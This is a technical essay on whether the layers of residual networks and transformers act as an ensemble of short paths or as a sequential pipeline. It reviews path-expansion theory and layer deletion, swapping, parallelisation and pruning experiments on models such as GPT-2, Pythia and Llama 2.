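If a deep network relies mainly on short paths, a shallow network with many parallel branches should be nearly as accurate. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks of about 1.7 million weights each. A 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block had an error of 6.42%, and two 110-layer residual networks had errors of 6.37% and 6.61%. An 8-layer network with 23 branches did worse, at 7.37%. On this task, width can replace most of the depth, though the deep networks may reach similar accuracy by a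 different computation.

### A network of 50 linear blocks

A small calculation shows how the rarest paths can dominate. Suppose that the stream is a single number, starting at 1, and that each of 50 blocks adds 0.1 times whatever it receives. A path through $k$ blocks then contributes $0.1^k$, and all paths of that length together contribute

$$\binom{50}{k} \times 0.1^k$$

| Blocks on the path | Number of paths | Contribution of each | Contribution of all |
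|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.1 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 0.01 | 12.25 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 0.0001 | 23.03 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | 0.00001 | 21.19 |
| 10 | about 10 billion | $10^{-10}$ | 1.03 |
| 25 | about 126 trillion | $10^{-25}$ | about $10^{-11}$ |

The contributions from paths of all lengths add up to $1.1^{50}$, or about 117.4. The typical path goes through 25 blocks, but such paths contribute almost nothing. Weighted by contribution, the average path length is $50 \times 0.1/1.1$, or about 4.5 blocks. Paths through at most nine blocks make up 99% of the output, although only about three paths in a million are that short.

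The blocks still depend on one another. The last block receives 106.7 and adds 10.67, but if no other block had run, it would have received 1 and added 0.1. Deleting the first block directly removes only 0.1, but the final output falls by 10.67. Nearly all of that drop occurs because every later block receives less and so adds less. Since the output falls by only 9%, someone who looked only at the final number would conclude that the first block hardly mattered.

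With a single number, the reaction changes only the scale, which a final normalisation would hide. In a real network, it can also change the direction of the vector. The calculation still shows that short paths can dominate the output without the blocks being independent. Each step in a path of four or five depends on the one before, and the network contains millions of such paths.

Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, derived a similar distribution for networks with nonlinear blocks, using a method from the physics of disordered magnets. In a network of depth $p$, they give paths of length $r$ a weight proportional to

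$$\binom{p-1}{r-1}\beta^r$$

The number $\beta$ corresponds to the gain of 0.1 in the example, and it grows with the size of the network's weights and with its width. In deep networks, the total weight of the paths is concentrated in a narrow band around the length $\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\,p$. With 100 layers, this length is about 9 for $\beta = 0.1$, 33 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 67 for $\beta = 2$. Veit and colleagues measured a gradient centred on paths through about 11 of 54 blocks, which by the same formula would correspond to a gain of roughly 0.26 per block.

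With a common weight initialisation, $\beta$ starts below 1, so paths shorter than half the depth dominate. Littwin and Wolf argue that training then shifts the balance towards longer paths. Once the short paths have learned most of what they can, the gradient comes mainly from longer ones and increases the scale of the weights, which raises $\beta$. They proved this for a simplified network with a single skip connection. In a 10-layer network, the normalisation scaling factors rose steadily during training, as did the overall size of the weights in a network without normalisation.

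These measurements confirm that the scale grows, but they don't measure path lengths directly. The derivation also assumes that the network's units switch on and off independently and that a limited set of weight values recurs evenly throughout the network. Littwin and Wolf acknowledge that such assumptions do not hold in practice. Their argument is still compatible with the results of Veit and colleagues, who measured a network after training. By then, the emphasis could have moved to longer paths that were still well short of the network's full depth.

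### Path expansion in attention-only transformers

For transformers, Elhage and colleagues developed the corresponding expansion, in models that have attention but no MLPs. They also left normalisation aside. Let $t$ stand for the tokens of the text, $W_E$ for the embedding matrix and $H_l$ for the combined effect of all heads in layer $l$. A two-layer model then computes

$$\text{logits} = W_U (I + H_2)(I + H_1) W_E\, t$$

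and multiplying out gives

$$\text{logits} = W_U W_E\, t + W_U H_1 W_E\, t + W_U H_2 W_E\, t + W_U H_2 H_1 W_E\, t$$

The first term is the direct path from the embedding to the output. The next two contain paths through a single head, and the last contains paths through one head in each layer. If each layer has 12 heads, there are one direct path, 24 paths through one head, and 144 through two. Elhage and colleagues call each pair of heads in the last term a virtual attention head, because it moves information as a single head would. For example, if both heads attend one token back, the virtual head attends two tokens back.

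We can multiply out only if $H_1$ and $H_2$ are linear, and a head is linear only when its attention pattern, the weights it gives to different positions, is fixed. The model computes this pattern with a softmax, which is not linear. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model twice, recording the patterns in the first run and imposing them in the second. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the expansion is exact. It describes how the model produced its output on one particular text. If a first-layer head were missing, the second-layer patterns would change, and the recorded ones would no longer apply.

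"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses the same method to measure how much the longer paths matter. The first run imposed the recorded attention patterns and saved each head's output without adding it to the stream, which left only the direct path. The second run added these saved outputs to the stream. Because they had been computed from the embeddings alone, this run included paths through one head but not through two. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures the value of the paths added. In the paper's two-layer model, paths through two heads made little difference.

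Despite this result, the second layer does depend on the first. The same model contains induction heads, which need what the first layer writes to find the right position. The procedure holds their attention fixed, so a two-step mechanism appears in the expansion as a path through one head. Elhage and colleagues warn that their measurement does not capture this kind of dependence, and they expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

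In *Attention is Not All You Need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) used a similar expansion to argue that transformers rely on short paths. Attention replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average over positions, so repeated attention makes the positions more alike. They proved that in a network with neither skip connections nor MLPs, each layer can cube the size of the differences between positions, apart from a constant factor, if the weights are not too large. A difference of 0.1 would then become 0.001 and then 0.000000001. Skip connections prevent this by adding shorter paths. With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths go through exactly $l$ heads.

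"Attention Is Not All You Need" tested the ensemble view on six-layer networks trained to memorise random labels, sort letters, or decide which of a set of points lie on its outer boundary. After training, the networks made predictions using only the summed outputs of randomly sampled paths of a given length. Paths through one head were more than 80% accurate at memorising, 60% at sorting and 65% at finding the boundary. Longer paths did little better than guessing, and the path that skips every layer gave no useful information.

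But paths that are useless on their own may still improve a prediction when added to others. Each path in this expansion also uses the attention patterns of the full network. For example, a path that skips the first five layers and goes through one head in layer 6 uses a pattern that the model computed from a residual stream that includes the outputs of all five. So part of the short paths' accuracy may come from layers they skip. Dong and colleagues themselves describe the members of this ensemble as interdependent.

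### The residual expansion theorem

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived an expansion that allows for nonlinear blocks. They multiply each block's output by a small number $\lambda$, so that block $i$ turns $z$ into $z + \lambda F_i(z)$. For $n$ blocks in a row, their theorem gives

$$R(z) = z + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F'_j(z)\,F_i(z) + O(\lambda^3)$$

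where $F'_j(z)$ is the derivative of $F_j$ at $z$, and $O(\lambda^3)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $\lambda^3$ when $\lambda$ gets smaller.

The proof adds one block at a time. The last block receives $z$ plus the small changes made by the earlier blocks. A Taylor expansion splits the last block's output into its output on $z$ alone and a correction proportional to those changes. The new $\lambda^2$ terms come from this correction.

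In the first sum, every block works directly on the original input, so this sum is an ensemble in the full sense, with $n$ members that do not use one another's output. The second sum has a term for every pair of blocks, which measures how the earlier block changes what the later one adds. The dependence between blocks required for a pipeline is therefore in the second sum and the ones after it.

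Those later terms differ from the paths of the unravelled network, in which one block's output becomes the next block's input. If $F_2(x) = x^2$, the path through both blocks is $F_2(F_1(z)) = F_1(z)^2$, but the term in the theorem is $2z\,F_1(z)$, which also depends on the part of the stream that skipped the first block.

Dherin and Munn present the theorem as proof of the ensemble view, since adding blocks adds members to each sum. The theorem also explains why very deep networks are hard to train without normalisation. The number of terms of order $k$ grows roughly as $n^k/k!$, so the output can explode unless $\lambda$ shrinks as the network gets deeper. They confirmed this on CIFAR-10. Without normalisation or scaling, a network with 10 blocks reached 85.2% accuracy, but networks with 100 and 1,000 blocks could not be trained. With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$, these deeper networks reached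 89.0% and 86.8%, close to the 89.0% and 88.3% reached with normalisation.

The theorem does not establish that the first sum accounts for most of the output, which depends on the number of blocks and the size of their contributions. In the example with 50 linear blocks and a gain of 0.1, the input and the first sum together make up 6 out of 117.4, or 5%. If the gain were 0.02, which is $1/n$, they would make up 2 out of 2.69, or 74%. A standard transformer has no factor $\lambda$, so nothing in its design keeps the later sums small.

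### From a sum to an ensemble

The formula for three blocks contains eight paths, but it is a sum of only four terms, and two of these combine several paths inside a nonlinear function. Another reviewer for NIPS objected that the unravelled view is exact only when the blocks are linear. The same problem arises within a single transformer layer, which turns $x$ into

$$x + \text{Attention}(x) + \text{MLP}\big(x + \text{Attention}(x)\big)$$

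To get four separate paths, the last term would have to equal $\text{MLP}(x) + \text{MLP}(\text{Attention}(x))$, and for a nonlinear MLP it generally doesn't.

If a unit computes $f(x) = \max(0, x - 1)$ and receives 1 from each of two paths, it outputs $f(2) = 1$. Either path alone would produce $f(1) = 0$, so the output isn't the sum of their separate effects, and there is no correct way to divide it between them. Language models can use such units to combine facts, for example by promoting "Austin" only when both "Texas" and "capital" are present in the residual stream.

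Normalisation makes each path's contribution depend on the other paths, even where the blocks are linear. Suppose that one path outputs the vector (3, 0) and another outputs (0, 4). Their sum has length 5, and dividing by this length gives (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first path changes the result to (0, 1), so the second path's contribution grows from 0.8 to 1 although its output hasn't changed.

The paths also share their weights. A network with 54 blocks has $2^{54}$ paths but only 54 sets of block weights, and each block lies on half of the paths. A flaw in one block therefore affects half of the paths, whereas in an ordinary ensemble, researchers train the members separately, so one can fail without affecting the others. Sharing weights also weakens any argument that the paths' errors cancel, because that requires the errors to be at least partly independent.

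The first NIPS reviewer added that the paper never defines an ensemble and its experiments don't exclude an "echo chamber" in which every member votes the same way. Such a network would tolerate deletions very well but gain nothing from having many members. The reviewer also compared the unravelled view to multiplying out $(1+x_1)(1+x_2)\cdots(1+x_n)$. The result has $2^n$ terms but is hardly more complicated than the single-term product $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$.

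One reply is that the paths remain well defined even if their effects don't add up. In the formula for three blocks, a researcher can change one of the eight copies of $y_0$, leave the other seven alone, and measure how the output changes. This gives the exact effect of that path, given everything else in the network, though the eight effects need not sum to the effect of changing all the copies together. Wang and colleagues used the same principle when they altered what one attention head sends to another in GPT-2.

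*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead writes a network's output as a sum of path terms, built from truncated Taylor series, plus a remainder for what the sum leaves out. The remainder is zero for linear blocks once the series includes the linear term, but for nonlinear blocks it generally does not vanish, however many terms the series has. The paper therefore describes the expansion as a way to rewrite a network, not to approximate it.

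In several GPT models, the logits from simpler versions of the expansion, with far fewer terms than $2^L$, had an average cosine similarity close to 1 with the real logits. Chen and colleagues also used individual paths to guess what parts of a model do, without running the model on any text. In OLMo-7B, an open language model, the path through one early MLP promoted the ending "-ing". Deleting the MLPs and attention heads they picked out this way always lowered the relevant logits, but for four attention heads the drops ranged from 0.0001 to 0.157. Chen and colleagues suggest that some drops may have been so small because other components produce the same predictions and because they examined only some of the paths.

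Hewitt's objection in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* is compatible with this kind of defence, since he wants researchers to judge each method by its results and not by the architecture. By that standard, the results of the deletion and shuffling experiments still hold for trained image networks, despite the nonlinearity objection.

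## What the two views predict and where they conflict

Veit and colleagues took their deletion experiments on image networks as evidence of an ensemble, whereas Greff and colleagues explained the same results by iterative refinement. Jastrzębski and colleagues call these two schools of thought and say both may be partly right. The disagreement is hard to settle because researchers use "ensemble" and "pipeline" for several different claims, only some of which conflict.

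### Four meanings of "ensemble"

The weakest claim is that the output is a sum over paths. To the extent that the unravelled network is an accurate description, this follows from the residual connections, so it holds for untrained models as well as trained ones. It doesn't predict what deleting a layer will do.

Redundancy means that losing one part of a trained model does little harm, because other parts supply the same thing. Lad and colleagues mean this when they suggest that the second half of a language model produces its predictions by ensembling. They compare the subnetworks to voters, so interfering with one should rarely change the prediction. Their main evidence is that deleting a single layer usually does their models little harm.

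Averaging of errors requires that several layers attempt the same thing but make different mistakes. Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, use an identity from the theory of ensembles. If $n$ estimates $u_i$ have the mean $\bar{u}$, and the correct value is $t$, then

$$(t - \bar{u})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (t - u_i)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\bar{u} - u_i)^2$$

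The first term on the right is the average squared error of the estimates, and the second is their diversity. Suppose the correct value is 10 and the estimates are 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors average 7 and their diversity is 6, so the squared error of their mean is 1. If all three estimates were 8, the diversity would be zero and the squared error of the mean would be 4, the same as for a single estimate. Three identical layers would therefore form the kind of "echo chamber" that the NIPS reviewer described.

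Kamigaito and colleagues treat the direct contribution of each attention sublayer, MLP and embedding to the logits as a separate estimate. But the identity holds for any list of numbers, however they were produced. The layers of a pipeline also make different contributions, so high diversity is not evidence that layers work independently.

Finally, "ensemble" can mean a division of labour, in which different layers handle different inputs. These layers don't substitute for each other, so deleting one seriously harms performance on the inputs it handles. Performance on other inputs is unaffected, so the average harm over a large body of text may look mild.

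### Three meanings of "pipeline"

Besides distinct stages and iterative refinement, "pipeline" can mean a more general property, order dependence: the output changes when layers trade places.

If swapping two layers harms a model's performance, this does not prove that the later layer uses the earlier one's output, because a swap changes the input of both layers. Suppose that the stream is a single number that starts at 1, that the first layer doubles it, and that the second adds 3 regardless of its input. The stream goes to 2 and then 5 in the normal order, but to 4 and then 8 in the reverse order. The result changes even though what the second layer adds does not depend on the first, because the first layer now doubles 4 instead of 1.

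### Where the claims exclude each other

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, give an exact criterion for independence. With $g_i$ and $g_j$ for the writes of an earlier and a later layer, they define

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

The two views conflict over how much an earlier layer's write changes a later layer's write. If it changes nothing, the two layers compute independently, even though one runs after the other. Distinct stages and iterative refinement both require some effect, while an ensemble of independent layers requires the effect to be close to zero.

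Redundancy, averaging and division of labour are compatible with either view, though this is least obvious for averaging. Greff and colleagues derive highway networks, a relative of residual networks with learned gates, by letting each layer blend the estimate it receives with a new one of its own. Suppose three layers produce new estimates of 8, 11 and 14, and each moves the stream to the mean of the estimates so far. Starting from 0, they add 8, 1.5 and 1.5, and the stream ends at 11. The errors cancel as they would in a vote, but the second and third layers have to read the stream to compute how much to add.

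Distinct stages are also compatible with redundancy if each stage contains several layers. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) suggest that layers may form groups with different tasks, and that errors average out within each group. They illustrate this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters should continue with "Seattle". They corrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and restored one internal vector at a time from an intact run. Two groups of layers stood out. The earlier group retrieves information about the Space Needle, and the later one extracts "Seattle". Within each group, the recovery fluctuated from layer to layer, which they take as a sign that the knowledge is spread over several layers. The experiment supports the two stages better than the averaging,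 because it locates information without measuring whether errors cancel.

The table sets out what each claim predicts. For averaging and division of labour, it assumes that the layers are independent.

| Claim | Delete one layer | Swap two neighbours | Run layers in parallel and add their writes | Add more layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over paths | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Each new layer doubles the number of paths |
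| Redundancy | Little harm | Little harm | Little harm, unless one layer is a standby for another | Little gain |
| Averaging of errors | Slightly larger error | No change | No change | Gains that shrink with each layer |
| Division of labour | Serious harm on a few inputs | No change | No change | Gains while some inputs remain uncovered |
| Order dependence | Harm if later layers need the deleted one | Harm | Harm | Longer chains become possible |
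| Distinct stages, one layer each | Serious harm that spreads to later stages | Serious harm | Serious harm | New stages on top of the old ones |
| Iterative refinement | Mild harm, because later layers correct more | Little harm | Overshoot, because all layers correct the same error | Smaller steps and a smaller final error |

If deleting a layer ruins the output, that is evidence against redundancy and averaging, but if it does little harm, the result fits redundancy, averaging and refinement equally well. Swapping layers doesn't distinguish these three either. Greff and colleagues expect refining layers to be largely interchangeable, though they note that a network could learn to depend on a particular order of refinements.

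Running layers in parallel is more informative. Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, give two consecutive layers the same input and add both writes to the stream. For whole layers, this replaces

$$h + g_1(h) + g_2\big(h + g_1(h)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad h + g_1(h) + g_2(h)$$

The two differ by exactly $\delta_{12}$. In the example where one layer doubles and the next adds 3, the parallel version gives 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, the same as the normal order, which correctly shows that the second layer doesn't depend on the first. In a full model, however, later layers may hide the difference before it reaches the output. An unchanged prediction then means that any dependence didn't matter for that prediction, but it may still exist.

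Comparing models of different depths can help distinguish a series of distinct stages from refinement or averaging. Liu and colleagues point out that if every layer built a new level of abstraction, a deeper model would have the same early layers as a shallow one, with new levels above them. If the layers instead refine or average, each should make a smaller change in a deeper model. To tell refinement from averaging, researchers have to measure how fast the loss falls with depth.

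### Three layers that halve the error

In the earlier example of refinement, each of three layers closes half of the remaining gap. If the stream instead starts at 0 and the target is 1, the error falls from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. Deleting any one layer leaves an error of 0.25, and swapping layers changes nothing.

By these two tests, the layers look like an ensemble. But what each layer adds depends on the layers before it, since later layers add more when an earlier one is missing.

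By contrast, three layers are independent by Kim and Lim's criterion if each adds a fixed third of the answer regardless of its input.

| Intervention | Error left by halving layers | Error left by fixed thirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0 |
| Delete one layer | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Swap two layers | 0.125 | 0 |
| Run all three in parallel, add the writes | 0.5 (overshoot) | 0 |
| Run all three in parallel, average the writes | 0.5 | 0.667 |
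| Repeat the averaged version three times | 0.125 | 0 |

Deleting a layer raises the error by 0.125 in the dependent model and by 0.333 in the independent one, so the model whose layers rely on each other is more robust. The relative gap widens with depth. With ten layers that each halve the error, the final error is about 0.001, rising to 0.002 with one layer missing and to 0.03 with five missing. With ten layers that each add a fixed tenth, the error would be 0.1 after one deletion and 0.5 after five.

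Robustness to deletion therefore does not prove independence. Veit and colleagues concluded from their deletions that paths "do not strongly depend on each other", but a chain of refining layers would give a similar result, including a smooth rise in error as more layers are deleted. Greff and colleagues also explain that a layer can still function without its predecessor because it receives the same kind of estimate, only a worse one. They object that the ensemble view does not explain this, since a layer in a shallow subnetwork must handle inputs that vary with which other layers are present.

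The results also depend on how researchers combine parallel layers. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) average the layers' outputs instead of adding their writes. In the toy models, averaging cuts the total write to a third of its size, which harms even the independent layers. Sun and colleagues also feed the averaged result back through the same layers several times, reasoning that some layers may contribute only once they receive a suitable input. In the toy models, three passes restore the original result for both independent and dependent layers, so such a recovery would not prove that the layers needed each other's output.

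The two models differ most clearly in whether the remaining layers change their output when one is removed. Without the first halving layer, its contribution of 0.5 is lost, but the final estimate falls by only 0.125 because the other two layers add 0.375 more than before. This is self-repair, in which later components change their output to make up for a deleted one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the deleted component's direct contribution to that logit. This gives −0.125 − (−0.5) = 0.375 for the halving layers and zero for the layers that add fixed thirds.

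McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed such a reaction in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they replaced the output of the attention sublayer in layer 18 with its output on other prompts, the attention sublayer in layer 20 contributed more to the original prediction, which partly compensated for the change. Lad and colleagues count self-repair as support for parallel computational paths. It suggests that the model has a backup, but layer 20 is not independent of layer 18, because its output changes in response to the change in layer 18.

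Some self-repair would occur even in a pure ensemble, without any later layer reacting to the deletion. A deletion usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation scales up the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair of attention heads to this effect.

### Token detectors in the OPT models

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found a clear division of labour in OPT, a family of language models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They studied the MLP neurons, the numbers each MLP computes between its two matrix multiplications. In OPT, an inactive neuron is exactly zero and adds nothing to the stream.

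They ran the models on more than five million tokens of text and searched the lower half of each model for token detectors, which are neurons that respond to a handful of tokens regardless of context. A detector had to be active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens occurred, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. In the largest model, one detector in layer 5 responds to several spellings of "weather" and promotes "patterns" and "conditions" as the next token. Another, in layer 10, responds to forms of "school" and promotes "district".

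The largest model has 5,351 such neurons. Together they cover over 10,000 tokens, but no single layer covers more than about 1,500, and most of the tokens that a layer covers have no detector in the layers below. Voita and colleagues call this behaviour "ensemble-like (as opposed to sequential)" and compare it to a divide-and-conquer strategy.

The comparison is partly right. Nothing suggests that the model builds its detector for "school" out of its detector for "weather". Higher layers seem to extend a list of tokens that lower layers began, which we would not expect if each layer worked at a new level of abstraction.

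But these layers are not redundant, whereas the voters in Lad and colleagues' account would be. If a layer contains the only detector for "weather", no other layer can take its place. Voita and colleagues also found their ensemble in the lower half of the model, while Lad and colleagues place theirs in the upper half. The two papers use "ensemble" for different behaviour in different layers, so neither result confirms the other.

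A division of labour does not exclude sequential computation either, since the stages of a pipeline also have different jobs. The detectors may depend on one another. Over 80% of them write in a direction that points away from the token that triggered them, so the "weather" detector in layer 5 partly removes "weather" from the stream. A neuron in layer 10 would then have less of it to detect. Higher layers might therefore cover different tokens because lower layers have already partly removed the others. Alternatively, training may have assigned tokens to layers in a way that keeps the detectors from ever affecting each other when the model runs.

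Voita and colleagues recorded which neurons were active but did not delete any, so their data fit both explanations. One could test the explanations by deleting the "weather" detector in layer 5 and checking whether neurons in later layers begin to respond to the word. Even if none did, this would show only that the detectors are independent of one another, and they are a small minority of the neurons. A single layer of the largest model has more than 35,000 MLP neurons, and those that are not detectors could still take part in sequential computation.

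## What happens when layers are deleted, reordered or run in parallel

Researchers test dependence between layers by deleting a layer, swapping it with its neighbour or running the two in parallel, but these interventions measure different things. Suppose two consecutive layers have writes $g_1$ and $g_2$. As in Kim and Lim's criterion, let $\delta_{12}$ be the change the first layer's write causes in the second's, and let $\delta_{21}$ be the change in the first layer's write when the second layer runs before it. The table shows how each intervention changes the stream just after the two layers.

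| Intervention | Change in the stream |
|---|---|
| Delete the first layer | $-g_1(h) - \delta_{12}$ |
| Swap the two layers | $\delta_{21} - \delta_{12}$ |
| Run both on the same input and add the writes | $-\delta_{12}$ |

Of the three tests, only running layers in parallel isolates how much a later layer depends on an earlier layer's output. Deleting a layer also removes what it adds to the residual stream, which does some harm even in a pure ensemble. Swapping two layers changes the input to both, and the two effects can cancel, as they do for the layers that each halve the remaining error.

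### Deleting one layer or swapping two neighbours

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn, and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They ran the models on a million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. The 2025 conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, reports that the altered models ranked the same token first as the intact models at 72–95% of positions, which is how they measure retained top-1 accuracy.

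Deleting a single layer changes up to 28% of a GPT-2 model's predictions, a considerable loss given that one layer is only 2% to 8% of the model's depth. The loss is mild mainly by comparison with VGG, an older image network that Veit and colleagues reduced to guessing by deleting any one layer. Models with more layers lost less, as both the pipeline and ensemble views predict, because each layer of a deeper model does less of the work.

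The first layer was an exception in every model. Deleting it, or swapping the first two layers, made the model spread its probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer works as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run at the same time, so the first MLP receives only the current token and can't use any context. All later layers learned to work with the first layer's output, so deleting that layer gives them a kind of input they never received in training. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions.

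Away from the ends of the model, a swap did less harm than a deletion. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the model's operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. The results in the table also fit a weaker interpretation. A swap keeps both writes and changes them only through $\delta_{12}$ and $\delta_{21}$, so it can do less harm than a deletion whenever these are small compared with the writes, even if they aren't zero.

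GPT-2 tolerated the changes better than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suspect that training GPT-2 with dropout helped, because dropout sets random internal values to zero and so probably encourages redundancy. They also suspect that GPT-2's smaller layers helped, because deleting one removes fewer parameters. Some of the robustness may therefore come from how a model was trained rather than from residual connections.

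### Rearranging the middle layers

Sun and colleagues altered stretches of middle layers, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and a 24-layer BERT. They left the first and last layers in place and tested progressively longer stretches. They scored each version of Llama 2 on five benchmarks, scaled so that 0 was random guessing and 1 was the intact model's score, and took the median.

The variants ranked as follows, from most to least harmful:

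1. replacing every layer in the stretch with a copy of the centre layer
2. skipping the stretch
3. running its layers in parallel and averaging the results
4. running its layers in reverse order
5. running them in random order
6. running them in parallel and feeding the average back in, three times over

Replacing the middle layers with copies of one of them hurt the model more than skipping them did, which rules out the simplest kind of redundancy, in which all middle layers do the same thing. Sun and colleagues found that the copies pushed the residual stream away from its usual directions, whereas skipping the layers left it similar to the intact model's. An update that helps when added once can do damage when the model adds a dozen similar ones.

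Reordering layers did less harm than skipping them, so layers can still contribute when their input comes from an unfamiliar place in the sequence. But random order did better than reverse order, which would not happen if the layers were independent. Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because a random shuffle leaves half of the pairs of layers in the right order on average, while reversing leaves none. If so, order matters in the middle of the model too.

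The success of the repeated passes is weak evidence that layers need each other's output, because extra passes also make up for the averaging, as they did in the toy models. Sun and colleagues tried up to 28 passes and found that the best number was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers. Independent layers would give the same result. If $M$ layers make fixed writes, each averaged pass adds only $1/M$ of their sum, so it takes $M$ passes to restore the full sum.

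Scores fell fastest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and on the science questions in ARC. They fell more slowly on WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which test common sense. In one example, a version of Llama 2 with a few middle layers run in parallel was asked for the total cost of some clothes. It set up the right multiplications but got the products wrong, giving $142 instead of $126 for three items at $42 each.

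This fits the pipeline view for arithmetic, where a later step needs the result of an earlier one. But arithmetic could fail even if the layers involved work independently, because it leaves little room for error. A slightly distorted residual stream may be good enough to choose the more sensible of two sentences but not to produce three correct digits.

The pattern was much the same in Mistral-7B, but Pythia was more sensitive, especially to changes in order. Sun and colleagues also skipped the same fraction of layers in Llama 2 models with 32, 40 and 80 layers and found similar declines in performance. If a fixed number of middle layers were indispensable regardless of depth, performance would have declined much less in the deeper models.

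### Running neighbouring layers in parallel

Calvo González and colleagues came closer to a clean test of whether layers depend on one another by adding the layers' contributions instead of averaging them. They altered every possible contiguous stretch of layers in Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity, which was 6.2 for the intact model. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised it to 9.1, and running layers 17 to 27 all in parallel raised it to 9.3.

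They could alter a much longer stretch by running the layers in pairs. Both layers in a pair worked on the same input, and the next pair received the result. Doing this from layer 4 to layer 29 raised perplexity to 9.1 and cut the number of sequential steps from 32 to 19. Groups of three did less well. Thirteen pairs break only 13 links between a layer and an earlier one, whereas ten layers in parallel break 45. Since the perplexities were similar, they suggest, if anything, that each broken link between neighbours did more harm, and not that neighbours depend on each other less than distant layers do.

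Calvo González and colleagues call the rise to 9.1 a minor degradation. It means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the true next token fell from 16% to about 11%. The model keeps most of its ability after losing 13 sequential steps, but neighbouring layers clearly depend on each other somewhat.

Running shorter stretches of layers in parallel barely changed scores on some benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama 2 7B. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options, and 50% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two.

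| Layers in pairs | Sequential steps | MMLU | ARC Challenge | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 45.8 | 52.0 | 78.2 | 80.1 |
| 14 to 28 | 25 | 45.3 | 49.5 | 76.7 | 78.5 |
| 12 to 28 | 24 | 40.8 | 48.4 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| 10 to 28 | 23 | 35.2 | 44.9 | 73.7 | 78.3 |

Starting the stretch of paired layers at layer 10 instead of layer 14 halved the model's advantage over guessing on MMLU but hardly affected PIQA. Layers 10 to 13 may depend on one another more strongly than later layers do, at least in ways that matter for MMLU. But the change also increased the total number of pairs, so the damage may simply have passed a threshold.

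These scores come from a faster version of the method that doesn't separate the two layers completely. It adds the attention outputs of both layers before either MLP runs, so the second layer's MLP still receives the first layer's attention output. The scores therefore understate the harm that full separation would do.

In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, running layers 13 to 25 in parallel pairs reduced the MMLU score from 56.1% to 46.9%. Fine-tuning only the parallel layers for 8,192 steps raised it to 53.0%, and further training didn't help. Fine-tuning therefore recovered about two thirds of the loss without restoring the original order. The remaining third may reflect computation that needs the layers to run one after another, but it may also reflect the limits of a short training run.

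### Removing blocks of deep layers

Pruning means deleting parts of a model permanently to make it smaller and faster. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned whole blocks of layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they compared the stream before and after it by the angular distance

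$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos \left( \frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\| \, \|h_{l+n}\|} \right)$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. Gromov and colleagues deleted the block with the smallest distance and then "healed" the model with a little fine-tuning on ordinary web text.

Deleting a layer changes the input of every layer above it, so "The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" did not assume that layers are independent. It predicted that deletions would do little damage only where the residual stream changes slowly from layer to layer. In most of the models it tested, this was the deeper half, excluding the final layer. Mild damage there can therefore result from each layer adding little to the stream alone.

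MMLU scores stayed nearly flat as the pruned block grew and then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came after 45–55% of the layers were removed in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. After healing, the prediction loss on web text instead rose slowly and steadily with the number of missing layers, without a jump where MMLU collapsed. The flat stretch must therefore be partly due to the test. A multiple-choice score doesn't change until a wrong option overtakes the right one, so it can stay flat while the model gets worse.

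The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got worse at GSM8K and HellaSwag as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations: deep layers might matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge, or small errors might accumulate when the model writes many tokens before it answers. Even if each token had an independent 99% chance of being right, a 100-token text would be entirely right only 37% of the time.

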